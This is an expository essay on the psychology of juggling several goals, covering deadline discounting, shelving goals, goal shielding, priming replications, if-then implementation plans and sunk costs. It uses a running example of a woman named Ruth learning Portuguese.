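Ballard and colleagues tested the model in four experiments with a farming game, using data from 178 Australian undergraduates. Players grew two crops and tried to get each to 180 centimetres by the end of its growing season. They could water only one crop a week. In the first experiment, a watered crop grew by six centimetres a week on average, while the other stayed about the same height. One crop always had 90 centimetres to grow in 30 weeks. The other had between 30 and 150 centimetres to grow, and between 10 and 50 weeks to do it.

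The game replaced each finished crop with an equally demanding one, so that players could not free up time for one crop by finishing the other first. They still generally favoured the crop with the earlier deadline. The exception was the crop with the most growing to do, which needed about 25 weeks of watering. It had no realistic chance of finishing in a 10-week season, and players seem to have given up on it.

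The second experiment separated time pressure from discounting. Crops with short seasons grew faster when watered, so every crop needed as much time as its season allowed. Players still favoured the earlier deadline, which suggests that they discounted the future. In the third experiment, crops needed between a quarter of the time available and four times that amount. Players watered a crop most when it needed about as much time as it had, and less when it was very easy or nearly impossible, especially if its season was short. Louro and colleagues had found a similar pattern in how hard people tried.

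The fourth experiment varied the deadline, the gap and the time pressure together, and players again preferred earlier deadlines. Across all four experiments, the version of the model with both time pressure and discounting best explained the choices of 123 players (69%), while the original version best explained the choices of only 15.

These are good tests of how people schedule a simple task, but someone else chose the goals, and little happened if a crop failed. The game also showed players the height of each crop and the weeks remaining. Ruth has to guess how much Portuguese she still has to learn, and a goal such as being a good partner has no clear measure of progress or deadline. Unsworth and colleagues wonder whether gaps mean anything for goals that abstract, and note that researchers have mostly studied prioritization with small tasks.

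The discounting result suggests one way people neglect goals they care about. Ballard and colleagues give the example of an employee who has client briefs due every week and a more important report due at the end of the year. She keeps putting the briefs first because a new one is always due soon. She could set herself earlier deadlines for parts of the report, or reserve two hours for it every morning.

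Deadlines can also change how people feel about effort. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, participants avoided harder options when they had no goal to reach, as people usually do. When given goals and deadlines, they tended to choose the harder options. The researchers estimated how much each person discounted a reward for the effort it took, and under deadlines this discount was zero for all but one participant.

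Other researchers doubt that the remaining gap is what drives people. *Building momentum* proposes that people stick with a goal according to its momentum, which is their progress so far multiplied by their current rate of progress. If Ruth has learned eight chapters of Portuguese and done two practice papers, each at one per evening, her momentum is 8 for Portuguese and 2 for the papers. On this account, each chapter she finishes strengthens her attachment to Portuguese, while on the original gap model it weakens the pull. The two accounts would be hard to tell apart when someone is failing, because slow progress lowers both momentum and the chance of success. They differ most when someone is doing well and has nearly finished.

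People may not use a single rule from start to finish. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* (Ott, Marković and colleagues, 2020) points out that working out the best order for two distant goals can take too much effort to be practical, because it means thinking through many possible futures. The study examined how people combine planning with simple rules of thumb. Ballard and colleagues have also proposed a broader scheme in which motivation depends on distance, time and the rate of progress a goal requires. According to *Efficient integration of personal factors into the international classification of functioning*, the scheme allows motivation to rise or fall as someone gets closer to a goal. This flexibility makes the scheme easier to fit to different people and situations, but also harder to prove wrong.

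### Putting a goal on the shelf

Ruth could keep her two goals from competing every night by putting one aside until she finishes the other. Davydenko and colleagues studied such "frozen" goals in 2019, and many adults say they have at least one. The number depends on how long people must go without working on a goal before it counts as frozen, and on whether they are right that they are still committed to it.

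Mayer and Freund ran an experiment in 2022 to compare setting a goal aside temporarily with giving it up for good. The 214 participants read short texts online and answered quiz questions about them. Questions on health psychology earned points toward one prize draw, and questions on social psychology earned points toward another, with each prize worth about 100 euros. At first everyone tried to collect points for both draws. Then the researchers told 104 participants to give up one goal for the rest of the experiment and 110 to set one aside for the next round. Participants chose which goal.

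Both groups felt less torn between the goals afterwards, and by about the same amount, so shelving seems to bring as much relief as quitting, at least in the short run. People who had shelved a goal also regretted it less than people who had given one up. Shelving didn't leave people feeling that they were missing out, although Mayer and Freund had thought it might, since those people hadn't really let go.

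But people found the prize for a shelved goal less attractive once they had stopped working toward it, though the drop was smaller than among those who had quit. They also came to value the goal they were still pursuing more highly. No group carried on with both goals, so we can't tell how much of the drop would have happened anyway. Boredom alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because it should have made the other goal less attractive too.

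Of the 110 people who had shelved a goal, 61 returned to it when the time came to choose and 49 never did. Those who returned began to value it more again and the other goal less, while those who stayed away valued the shelved goal even less than before. People were more likely to stay away if they had strongly preferred the other goal from the start, or if the shelved goal had lost more value to them while they weren't working on it.

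This suggests how people can go from shelving a goal to quitting it without ever deciding to quit. The multiple-goal pursuit model treats a goal's importance as fixed, but here it changed with what people were doing. If Ruth shelves Portuguese in May, it may matter less to her by July. That makes her less likely to take it up again, and it may matter even less the longer she leaves it.

The experiment lasted less than an hour, though, and concerned prizes that nobody had wanted the day before. Over several years, a shelved goal might fade in the same way, or people might idealize it as they forget the tedious parts. Their circumstances may also change. Mayer and Freund give the example of crossing Morocco on a camel, which may sound adventurous at 25 but mostly uncomfortable at 50. Someone who shelved that trip in her twenties might list it among her goals for years and not realize that she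 no longer wants to go until she has the time and money.

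## How an active goal suppresses its rivals

In the multiple-goal pursuit model, every goal keeps pulling on a person, and she works on whichever pulls strongest. Suppose Ruth has decided to spend Tuesday evening on practice papers for her exam. If Portuguese kept pulling at nearly full strength, she would spend much of the evening wondering whether to switch. Reminders of a rival goal do seem to interfere in this way. According to Köpetz's summary of Shah and Kruglanski's *Priming against your will* (2002), a rival goal that came easily to mind drew resources away from the goal people were pursuing, so that they became less committed to it, made less progress and were worse at finding ways to reach it. Feedback on how they were doing also affected their feelings less.

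Goal shielding is the suppression of rival goals while a focal goal is active. It begins when something activates a goal the person is committed to, as when Ruth opens a practice paper. Her other goals then become harder to bring to mind. With fewer of them competing for her attention, she puts more effort into the paper. She can be as committed to Portuguese as ever, but if shielding works well, she won't think about it until she has finished the paper.

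### Measuring something people don't notice

People can't report which thoughts they failed to have, so researchers measure how quickly they recognise words. In a lexical-decision task, people see strings of letters on a screen and press one key if a string is a word and another if it is not. They recognise a word faster when a related idea is already on their minds. If Ruth took longer to recognise "Lisbon" after seeing "exam" than after seeing "table", that would suggest that thinking about her exam had suppressed thoughts of Portuguese.

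The first word may appear only for an instant, as in Köpetz's study of healthy activities, which makes it harder for people to guess what the experiment is about. In *Sweet lies*, a study of weight-concerned women, a word such as "chocolate" flashed for 50 milliseconds between two rows of Xs, and the women judged the letters that followed.

Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski reported six studies of shielding in *Forgetting all else* (2002). They consistently found that when a goal that people were committed to became active, alternative goals became harder to bring to mind. They also found that shielding helped people pursue and attain their goals.

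Some people shielded their goals more than others, partly because they were more committed to them. *Internal security vs. external options*, a study of behaviour at work, summarises the theory as saying that people suppress a goal's rivals more strongly when they are more committed to that goal. Köpetz's hungry students, who were slow to recognise words about dieting, fit this pattern. The kind of goal may matter too. According to the same summary, people are less likely to suppress goals they see as necessities than goals they aspire to. Ruth might therefore be more likely to think about her exam while working on her Portuguese than the other way round.

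Shah and colleagues found that shielding also depended on how anxious or depressed people were and how tenaciously they generally pursued goals. More anxious people seem to suppress rivals more, according to *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations*. Shielding also depended on the need for cognitive closure, which Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) describe as a need to have any answer on a topic rather than further ambiguity. Someone who dislikes open questions may plausibly also dislike having two goals in mind at once. But most of these differences between people existed before the experiments, so something else that anxious or tenacious people have in common could be responsible for the differences in shielding.

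### The closest substitutes suffer most

Shah and colleagues found that shielding was selective. People suppressed an alternative goal more when it served the same higher purpose as the focal goal, and less when it helped them reach the focal goal.

Ruth is learning Portuguese to get on with her partner's family, and learning to cook with her partner's mother would serve the same purpose. While she is working on her Portuguese, cooking should be harder for her to think of than her exam. This makes some sense, because cooking, unlike passing the exam, could replace Portuguese as a way to get on with the family. If she also wanted to spend a fortnight in Lisbon, that goal should stay easier to think of, since she could practise her Portuguese there.

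Ruth loses little by forgetting about cooking while her Portuguese is going well, because she is still getting closer to the family. But if her Portuguese is going badly, she needs to remember that cooking is another way to get closer to them. Shielding could then make her hold on to the subgoal of learning Portuguese for longer than her higher goal justifies.

According to *Shielding Intentions from Distraction* (Veling and van Knippenberg, 2006), Shah and colleagues think people learn to suppress rival goals through repetition. If Ruth pushes aside the thought of going out every time she sits down to study, eventually just thinking about studying will suppress it. Veling and van Knippenberg doubt that repetition fully explains the suppression, because people form too many specific intentions, and face too many possible distractions, to have learned in advance what to suppress for each intention.

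They tested whether people shield an intention they have only just formed. Students memorised the names of some fruits and animals and then did a lexical-decision task, during which they also had to press the space bar after three particular words. For some students these were "peach", "melon" and "mango". For these students, other fruits should be distracting, but animals should not. The 71 students in the analysis took an average of 698 milliseconds to recognise distracting words and 668 to recognise words from the other category, a small effect (d = 0.20). Students who slowed down more on the distracting words tended to press the space bar faster after their three words. In another experiment, with 55 students, the words that called for the space bar appeared much less often, and distracting words again slowed people down.

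This finding extends the idea of shielding but doesn't directly repeat the original studies. The students had no reason to care about peaches except to follow instructions and perhaps win a book token. The result suggests that related ideas may become harder to think of even without a deep commitment to a goal or years of practice.

### Suppression as a side effect of remembering

*Inhibition in goal systems* (McCulloch and colleagues, 2008) draws on research into retrieval-induced forgetting to propose that ordinary memory might explain the suppression. In a typical experiment, people study word pairs such as "fruit–peach" and "fruit–grape" and then practise recalling only "peach". Later they find "grape" harder to recall than words from a category they haven't practised at all. The usual explanation is that "fruit" brings both words to mind, and people have to suppress "grape" to recall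 "peach".

Goals might compete in the same way if they are ideas in memory, as goal-systems theory holds. When Ruth wonders how to get on with her partner's family, both Portuguese and cooking may occur to her, and each time she settles on Portuguese, cooking becomes a little harder to recall. This would explain why people most strongly suppress goals that serve the same purpose as the active one. Her exam has nothing to do with the family, so it doesn't come to mind and she doesn't need to suppress it.

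It is harder to explain why commitment matters with the retrieval account. If that account is right, recalling Portuguese should be enough to suppress similar goals, whether or not Ruth cares about learning it. Perhaps commitment has an indirect effect, because people more often recall the goals they care about. Researchers could test this by having people repeatedly recall a goal they don't hold, such as a friend's, and checking whether that suppresses similar goals as much as recalling their own goal does.

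McCulloch and colleagues ran two experiments in which people repeatedly recalled one means to a goal. This made competing means to the same goal harder to recall, though the effect depended on how the goals and means were related. The experiments tested rival means, so they are only indirect evidence about rival goals. They do suggest that people may not always find it easy to replace a means they have lost. Ruth could switch to her app if the school cancelled her Portuguese class, but after months of thinking about the class whenever she thought about Portuguese, the app might not occur to her straight away.

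It is also hard to show that people are suppressing anything. Ruth might fail to think of cooking because Portuguese always comes to mind first and gets in the way, even if cooking is as strong in her memory as ever. Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the Status of Inhibitory Mechanisms in Cognition*, warn that many effects that look like inhibition can be explained this way. But they also report a form of forgetting that classical interference theories can't explain, so they think suppression is real, at least in memory. Their finding doesn't settle whether suppression also explains the results with goals.

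### What people miss while they concentrate

People pursuing a goal have to keep distractions out, but they also have to monitor their surroundings for reasons to switch to another goal. Doing one well tends to make them worse at the other. Goschke and Dreisbach, in *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding* (2008), give the example of smelling fire while preparing a talk, which should interrupt the work. Someone who shielded the goal perfectly from distractions would not notice the smell.

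Goschke and Dreisbach tested this with 40 students in Dresden. Arrows pointing up, down, left or right appeared above, below or to either side of the centre of a screen. Half the students pressed a key to show which way each arrow pointed, and the other half to show where it was. When direction and position disagreed, as with an arrow on the right that pointed left, students felt pulled toward the wrong key. Psychologists call this a response conflict, and it slowed responses by about 30 or 40 milliseconds.

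The students also had another intention to remember. In some rounds they had to press the space bar whenever an arrow appeared below the centre, and in others whenever an arrow pointed down. These cues appeared in only 6 of the 204 trials in a round. Students missed them more often when the arrow also caused a conflict.

Conflict harmed students' ability to notice a cue much more when the cue depended on something they were trying to ignore. A student who was judging direction, for example, had to ignore position, so she was especially likely to miss a cue based on position if an arrow below the centre pointed left. This suggests that the conflict made students suppress the distracting information more strongly, along with the cue it contained. If conflict had simply made the task harder, it should have harmed their ability to notice either kind of cue about equally.

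Other researchers had already found that people are less distractible just after a conflict. Goschke and Dreisbach's results suggest that shielding gets stronger during the conflict itself. If larger obstacles have the same effect, people may be least open to alternatives when they are struggling to reach their goal. That is a big extrapolation from a task with arrows, though, and missing a cue had almost no consequences for the students.

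Students also slowed down when an arrow resembled a cue without being one. Those watching for arrows below the centre, for instance, hesitated over arrows elsewhere that pointed down. Goschke and Dreisbach had predicted this because they expected near misses to catch people's attention and make them check again. Students in the fruit experiment might likewise have seen "grape" and paused to check whether it was one of their three words. Their hesitation would then mean they were paying more attention to the distracting words. Such checking would also explain why the students who hesitated most were quickest with the space bar, since they might have been watching most carefully for the right words. So the reaction times in the fruit experiment are weaker evidence of suppression than they first appear.

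The best amount of shielding depends on what people are likely to miss. Suppose Ruth gets ten messages in an evening and loses three minutes of study to each one she reads. Ignoring them all saves her half an hour. Now suppose that one evening in fifty brings a message so important that missing it is as bad as losing ten hours. That averages 12 minutes lost per evening, so she should ignore her phone. If such messages came one evening in ten, the average loss would be an hour, and she should read them. A sensible person would therefore shield her goals more at some times than at others, even if she cared about them equally throughout.

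People do seem to neglect things that matter to them. In *The relational consequences of personal goal pursuits*, a doctoral dissertation, people focused on a personal goal neglected their goals for their relationship. They were also unwilling to do things for the relationship that would have set the personal goal back. Ruth's partner might reasonably complain about her exam, even though she is learning a language for his family's sake.

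But most people's shielding is imperfect. The University of Maryland's *Goal Systems*, a page about the theory behind much of this research, says we often "day-dream, ruminate, run to the fridge or check our e-mail". Unfinished goals can also keep coming back to mind. According to *Consider it done!*, people can quiet these thoughts until a planned time by committing to a specific plan for the goal. If Ruth decides to do her Portuguese homework on Thursday at six, she may not have to suppress thoughts of it on Tuesday.

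### How attention changes after a decision

People still choosing a goal have good reason to be open to any information, since it might affect the choice. Once they have decided, they mainly need to know when and how to act. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Mindsets and pre-conscious open-mindedness to incidental information*, tested whether attention narrows after a decision.

The researchers told 46 students at New York University that there were two tests of concentration, one verbal and one spatial, and that only the one that suited them would show their true potential. The tests were actually identical. Twenty-two students chose a test before they began. The other 24 put off choosing and kept asking themselves whether the test they were trying was right for them. All the students looked at rows of d's and p's with apostrophes above and below the letters, and counted the d's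 that had exactly two apostrophes. Before half of the rows, an irrelevant word such as "bone" or "flag" appeared for 300 milliseconds in the spot they were watching.

Afterwards the students took a surprise memory test, in which they saw the 28 words mixed with 28 new ones. Those who were still undecided recognised the words better. But they had been told to keep evaluating the earlier test, which gave them a reason to notice everything about it.

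Two further experiments avoided this problem. In what they believed was a separate study, some people first thought through a decision and others planned how to carry one out. Everyone then did the same counting task, and those who had been deliberating again remembered more of the irrelevant words.

Narrower attention didn't obviously help students concentrate. In the first experiment, they took about 0.6 seconds longer over rows that followed a word, and Fujita and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in speed or errors. Narrower attention also isn't quite the same as goal shielding, because a word like "flag" doesn't represent a competing goal. After a decision, people seem to become less open to irrelevant information in general, which would make them less likely to come across reasons to change their minds.

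They also become less balanced about the reasons they do consider. Fujita and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people planning how to carry out a decision thought of its advantages five times as often as its disadvantages. People who were still deciding considered both more evenly.

### When a temptation brings the goal to mind

A dieter who smells pizza has two goals, to enjoy eating and to lose weight. In-Mind's *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments* describes Stroebe's 2008 goal conflict model, which holds that the smell activates the goal of enjoying food, and that this goal then suppresses the goal of dieting. Dieters come to see the pizza as more attractive and even as bigger. On this account, the smell makes eating the focal goal, so shielding protects eating at the expense of dieting, the goal they care about more in the long run.

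Fishbach, Friedman and Kruglanski proposed in 2003 that a temptation can do the opposite and activate the goal it threatens. For some people, the smell of pizza calls their diet to mind, perhaps because they have so often had to think of it when faced with food. These dieters would not need to keep their diet in mind all day to remember it when they needed to.

Researchers can test for this link with a lexical-decision task like the one in *Sweet lies*, checking whether "chocolate" makes people quicker to recognise "slim". According to that study, earlier research found that such links help explain successful self-control.

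Each theory could be right about different people. *The Role of Motivation to Reduce Obesity among Elderly People* suggests that a temptation strengthens a more important goal when people care deeply about the goal, are actively working on it and have already learned to control themselves. This is plausible, but researchers need to identify such people before the experiment. If they only divide dieters into successes and failures afterwards, one theory or the other will fit any result.

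### Later doubts about priming

Much of this research depends on priming, and some famous priming results have not held up. *The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001) reported five experiments that activated a goal without people's awareness. In two, people who had seen words such as "strive" and "attain" did better on a demanding task than people who had seen neutral words. *Goal Priming in Dieters*, a 2012 review, said the finding had been replicated in areas from helping to earning money, and argued that such primes work only on people who already want the goal.

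A year later, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the experiments as closely as they could. With 98 people they found no effect, and the average results were slightly in the opposite direction. Bargh and colleagues had found a stronger effect when people waited five minutes between seeing the words and doing the task, so Harris and colleagues added the same delay in a second experiment with 66 people and again found no effect.

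These failures cast more doubt on some shielding research than on the rest. Bargh and colleagues claimed that a few words could make people try harder at a later task. Psychologists have very good evidence for a much smaller claim, that one word can affect how quickly someone recognises a related word a moment later. Goschke and Dreisbach's experiment doesn't depend on hidden primes, because they told students exactly what to look for. The same is true of the fruit experiment, whatever the slower responses mean. There is more reason to be cautious in drawing conclusions about real goals from reaction times, and in accepting claims that shielding depends on mood or personality.

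Reaction times alone can't show that a goal is involved. As *When your goals inspire my goals* points out, a word like "wealth" comes to mind more easily when someone wants to earn money, but also when they are only thinking about money. Similarly, someone who is slow to recognise "Lisbon" may want to learn Portuguese as much as ever, and the idea of Lisbon may just come to mind less easily.

More recent work has not always found suppression where it might be expected. In studies of colour memory, people suppress colours very similar to the one they are holding in mind. *Continuous goal representations* reports three experiments that looked for the same pattern when people switched between goals defined by colour, and found no such suppression. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the colours may not have been close enough, even when the researchers reduced the steps between them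 from 30 degrees to 10. The result doesn't directly contradict Shah and colleagues, because two goals can look alike without serving the same purpose.

Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, go further and suggest giving up the idea of inhibition as a mental process, because after a century of debate psychologists still can't agree on what it is. They would rather treat it as a result that people can bring about in various ways. On this view, the important question is how Ruth keeps Portuguese out of her mind on Tuesday evening. She might leave her phrasebook at the office or study in a library. She could also decide beforehand what to do if something threatens to distract her. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Regulation of Priming Effects on Behavior*, ran three experiments to test whether if-then plans of this kind protect people from primes that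 work against their goals.

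## How if-then plans turn goals into action

Ruth might keep Portuguese out of her mind all Tuesday evening and still not open her practice papers. Goal shielding helps people once they are working on a goal, but often they don't start. Sheeran and Webb (2016) estimate in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that people act on their intentions only about half the time.

### Why people don't do what they intend

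Sheeran and Webb report a correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour across 422 studies. If scores follow a bell curve, someone whose intention to exercise is stronger than average has about a 68% chance of exercising more than average. But many of these people may have been exercising already, and that habit could explain both their intentions and their behaviour. To get around this problem, researchers have strengthened people's intentions and measured the effect on behaviour. A medium-to-large change in intentions led to a smaller change in behaviour (d = 0.36).

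Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to. Some forget. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others miss their chance because it is brief, or because they haven't decided how to act. Having several means to a goal can then be a drawback. Ruth may spend an evening dithering between her app and practising with her partner, and do neither. People also neglect the preparation a goal requires, such as putting the textbook in their bag.

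People who do get started may lose track of their progress. Few people regularly check their bank balance or energy use, apparently because they would rather keep a good opinion of themselves. Psychologists call this the ostrich problem. In a meta-analysis of 138 programmes that encouraged people to monitor their progress, participants monitored it far more often (d = 1.98) and changed their behaviour somewhat (d = 0.40).

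People sometimes decide not to act on an intention because, when the moment comes, they have second thoughts or talk themselves into an indulgence, so we can't conclude that half of all intentions lapse unnoticed. Sheeran and Webb think the best indicator that someone will act on an intention is how stable it is over time, which predicts behaviour better than how certain she says she is.

Forgetting matters for the argument from the human case, which rests partly on the premise that people drop goals readily. If Ruth forgets her Portuguese homework, she hasn't changed her mind about learning the language, and with a better memory she would have done the homework. Because lapses like this come from limited ability, they are poor evidence that a more capable agent would drop its goals too.

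### What a plan adds to a goal

In the 1990s, Gollwitzer proposed that people could close much of the gap with implementation intentions, which are if-then plans that tie a specific situation to a specific action. Ruth's goal and one of her plans might look like this:

- **Goal:** "I intend to learn Portuguese."
- **Plan:** "If I sit down on the train to work, then I will open the app and do one lesson."

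Because the plan specifies when, where and how Ruth will study, she doesn't have to work this out every day, as she would with only the goal. She only has to notice that she is sitting on the train. "I'll use the app more" would not be an implementation intention, because it doesn't specify a situation in which to act.

The "if" part of a plan is supposed to make the situation it describes easier to notice. In *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe an experiment in which people repeated aloud what they heard in one ear while different words played in the other. When those words described the situation in their plan, planners got worse at repeating the words they were meant to repeat. People who had only set the goal were much less distracted. In other experiments, planners missed fewer of the cues they were looking for, without responding to similar cues by mistake.

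The "then" part is supposed to make the action more automatic, so people do it quickly, with little attention and without deciding again. Brandstätter and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they saw a number. Some also planned to press it especially fast if they saw a 3. These people became much faster at responding to 3s, even while doing a demanding second task.

Some of the evidence for automatic responses comes from brain recordings. Schweiger Gallo and colleagues had people with a spider phobia plan to ignore spiders. About 120 milliseconds after these people saw a picture of a spider, activity in their visual cortex was lower than usual. Conscious effort takes at least 300 milliseconds to start, so they can't have been deliberately calming themselves each time.

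### Whether planners just care more

If-then plans seem to do more than make people more determined. Brandstätter and colleagues asked hospital patients going through opiate withdrawal to write a short CV by the end of the day. Half planned when and where they would write it, and the others planned when and where they would eat lunch. Of those who planned the CV, 80% wrote one, while none of the others did, even though the two groups had said they were equally committed to writing it.

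A meta-analysis of 66 studies also found that making plans hardly affected people's commitment to their goals or their confidence that they could reach them.

Plans might also help by giving people useful advice that the comparison group doesn't get. To rule this out, Bayer and Gollwitzer gave people an intelligence test and the same piece of advice in two forms. Some people set a goal to tell themselves they could solve the problems. Others planned to tell themselves this whenever they started a new problem. Only the planners did better on the test.

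If-then plans can make people more persistent without making them care more about a goal. If Ruth does a Portuguese lesson on the train every morning from March onwards, a fellow passenger might think she has become more devoted to the language, when she has only found a better way to remember her lessons. It is therefore risky to infer commitment from effort, even steady effort.

### How well plans work

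*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 independent tests involving more than 8,000 participants. If-then plans improved goal achievement beyond any benefit of having the goal itself (d = 0.65), which is a large effect for something that takes a minute.

Later estimates are lower. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, combined 642 tests and found effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to pursue the goal. The studies in which people rehearsed their plans may have differed in other ways, so rehearsal may not explain all of the difference.

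The effect on behaviour was at the bottom of that range, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, and the average for all outcomes was 0.36. That average may still be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a study if it finds a clear effect. One way of correcting for this barely changed the average, but another cut it to 0.15. The two methods make different assumptions about which studies are missing, and nobody can check those assumptions without seeing the missing studies.

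Large field trials avoid some of these problems. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe one in *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, run by Neter and colleagues with about 30,000 people who were due for bowel cancer screening. Health records showed that planning multiplied the odds of taking the test by 1.17. If half of people would have taken it anyway, planning would raise the figure to about 54%. This is an effect of roughly 0.09 standard deviations (d).

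| Evidence | d | Non-planners whom the average planner outdoes |
|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 94 tests | 0.65 | 74% |
| Sheeran and colleagues, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| Sheeran and colleagues, all outcomes, with the larger correction for bias | 0.15 | 56% |
| Cancer screening trial | about 0.09 | 53% |

Keller and colleagues call the increase in screening substantial. It may well be for a health service, since four more people in every hundred means about 600 more if 15,000 make plans. But hardly anyone would notice an effect of that size in their own life. The trial may also have included many people who didn't much want to take the test, and plans help unmotivated people less.

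Some other field trials found larger effects. Two years after making plans about contraception, teenage women from deprived backgrounds had 42% fewer pregnancies than a comparison group. In a four-year trial with 6,155 adolescents, those who repeatedly made plans not to smoke were 6.5% less likely to have tried smoking. They had also received anti-smoking messages, so it is unclear how much the plans contributed.

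Plans don't help everyone. Planning when and how to get to class didn't improve attendance among students who were already conscientious, because they rarely missed class anyway. People who felt that others expected them to be perfect made less progress on their New Year's resolutions if they planned. Gollwitzer and Oettingen suggest that these people may not commit to a plan because they expect other people's demands to change.

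### Plans against cravings and distractions

People can also use plans to keep going once they have started. *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (Achtziger, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2008) reports two field experiments on this. In one, people who wanted to snack less planned how to deal with cravings for junk food. In the other, tennis players who wanted to win a match planned how to deal with disruptive thoughts, feelings and physical states. In both, the planners were more likely to reach their goals.

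This is a deliberate version of goal shielding, which otherwise happens without people noticing. It also lets people choose which distractions to keep out. If friends often invite Ruth out on the evening of her class, she could plan to ignore their messages until nine, or to reply by suggesting Friday. She could also plan the evening in such detail that the messages make little difference. Bayer and colleagues found that people who had planned how they would do a task were less affected by an unhelpful mood or by having just done something tiring.

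Habits are harder for plans to overcome. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen, a person follows the old habit or the new plan, whichever is stronger. They suspect that plans work worst when they specify only what not to do, such as "If I am bored, then I will not eat chocolate", because watching out for the habit might strengthen it. Planning to eat an apple or to ignore the chocolate should work better, though nobody had systematically compared these kinds of plan when they wrote. In a study of people who wanted to stop snacking, plans worked better when the "if" part named the reason for snacking, such as boredom, than when it named a place.

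### Whether plans make people rigid

An automatic response can be a problem if circumstances change. Suppose Ruth has planned to open her app on the train, but this morning her boss is sitting opposite and wants to talk. In *If-then planning*, Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer list flexibility, and how people behave in situations they haven't planned for, among current research topics.

Planning narrows people's attention. In an experiment by Parks-Stamm and colleagues, people listened to a story and tried to spot five-letter words. Everyone knew that "Laura" and "mouse" would come up most often, but some also made if-then plans for those two words. Those who did got better at responding to "Laura" and "mouse" but worse at responding to other five-letter words, which counted just as much. In two other experiments, words from a plan slowed people down even on unrelated tasks.

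Thinking about how to carry out a project can also make people bolder in general. Keller and Gollwitzer had people pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump made the balloon worth more but might burst it, and then they lost that money. People who had just been planning a personal project stopped later, on average, than people who had just been weighing up a decision. The second group burst fewer balloons but missed out on money by being too cautious, so the planners were not being reckless by pumping longer.

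Other findings suggest that people don't follow their plans blindly. Sheeran and colleagues had people plan how to solve puzzles quickly. The plans made them faster when the researchers had activated the goal of being fast, but not when they had activated the goal of being accurate. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that they had the kind of personality that succeeds by staying flexible. These people benefited less from their plans, presumably because they were less committed to them. If Ruth gives up Portuguese, she probably won't keep opening the app on the train just because she once planned to, unless it has become a habit.

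These safeguards work when people's goals have changed. They are less useful if Ruth still wants to learn Portuguese but the app is teaching her nothing. She then needs to notice the failure and respond to it.

People who make if-then plans can cut back on a failing behaviour when the failure is expensive enough. In one experiment, carrying on with a planned behaviour meant losing money. Both planners and people who had only set a goal cut back, but the planners cut back more and also became less committed to the goal. Losing money is an unusually clear sign of failure, though, and people with ordinary goals often get much vaguer ones.

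### Planning to stop

People can also include the signal in the plan. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation intentions and disengagement from a failing course of action*, put people in situations that usually tempt them to stay committed to something that is failing. They compared two kinds of plan, one for changing course and one for stopping to think about whether the course was still right. If Ruth were worried about her class, the two plans might be:

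- "If I fail two tests in a row, then I will switch to a private tutor."
- "If I fail two tests in a row, then I will think about whether this class is right for me."

Among people who had a bad experience before the failure, those with either kind of plan were more likely to disengage. Sheeran and Webb conclude from the research that intending to give up a futile effort is not enough to make people stop. So people can fail to act on an intention to quit, just as they can fail to act on an intention to exercise.

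Such a plan would help because Ruth sets the threshold in advance. Otherwise, she has to decide whether two failed tests are bad enough just after failing them, when she may most want to prove that choosing the class wasn't a mistake. The second plan gives her more room to consider what has changed, but also to make excuses.

Both plans are about a class, which is only a means to learning Portuguese. Planning to switch to a tutor could help Ruth hold on to her goal longer. Gollwitzer and Oettingen say that people can use the same technique to switch to another goal, but they still need an alternative in mind and have to know which signs of failure to look for.

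People can also try to avoid committing to hopeless goals. Oettingen developed a technique called mental contrasting, in which people imagine the future they want and then the main obstacle to it. Those who expect to succeed become strongly committed to the goal, while those who don't expect to succeed hold back. The obstacle can then become the "if" in an if-then plan. Ruth might imagine chatting easily with her partner's mother and then remember how tired she is after work. She would then either plan her lessons for the morning or admit that she is unlikely to keep them up.

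Stadler and colleagues taught middle-aged women to combine mental contrasting with if-then plans. Over 16 weeks, these women exercised nearly twice as much as women who had only received information about the benefits of exercise, a difference of about an hour per week. The study couldn't separate the effects of the two techniques. But in a study of students who snacked on unhealthy food, the combination worked better than either technique alone.

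So an if-then plan can make people either more persistent or quicker to quit, depending on what comes after "then". People can be good at carrying out goals without holding on to every one, because they can be just as systematic about stopping.

### Planning as a way to stop thinking about a goal

A specific plan can also help people with several goals set one aside for a while. Masicampo and Baumeister found in *Consider it done!* (2011) that such plans quiet intrusive thoughts about unfinished goals. If Ruth shelves Portuguese in May without deciding when to return to it, she may keep worrying about it while she studies for her exam. If she plans to sign up for a new class on the day after the exam, she may hardly think about Portuguese until then. She may be thinking about it less because her plan makes her more likely to go back to it, but an observer who never sees her study the language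 or hears her talk about it might think she has lost interest.

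## Why people hold on to goals too long

People often let New Year's resolutions slide without deciding to drop them, but when they are actively pursuing a goal and have to decide whether to continue, they tend to persist too long. Ruth might stay in a Portuguese class that is teaching her nothing because she has already paid for it, or just because she thinks of it as her class. Researchers first explained this persistence by what people had already spent. More recent experiments suggest that merely choosing a goal makes people reluctant to give it up.

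### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and can't get back. According to standard economics, it shouldn't affect what they do next, because they have lost it whatever they choose. Suppose Ruth has a ticket to a concert and a snowstorm begins. If she would stay at home with a free ticket, she should also stay at home with one she paid for.

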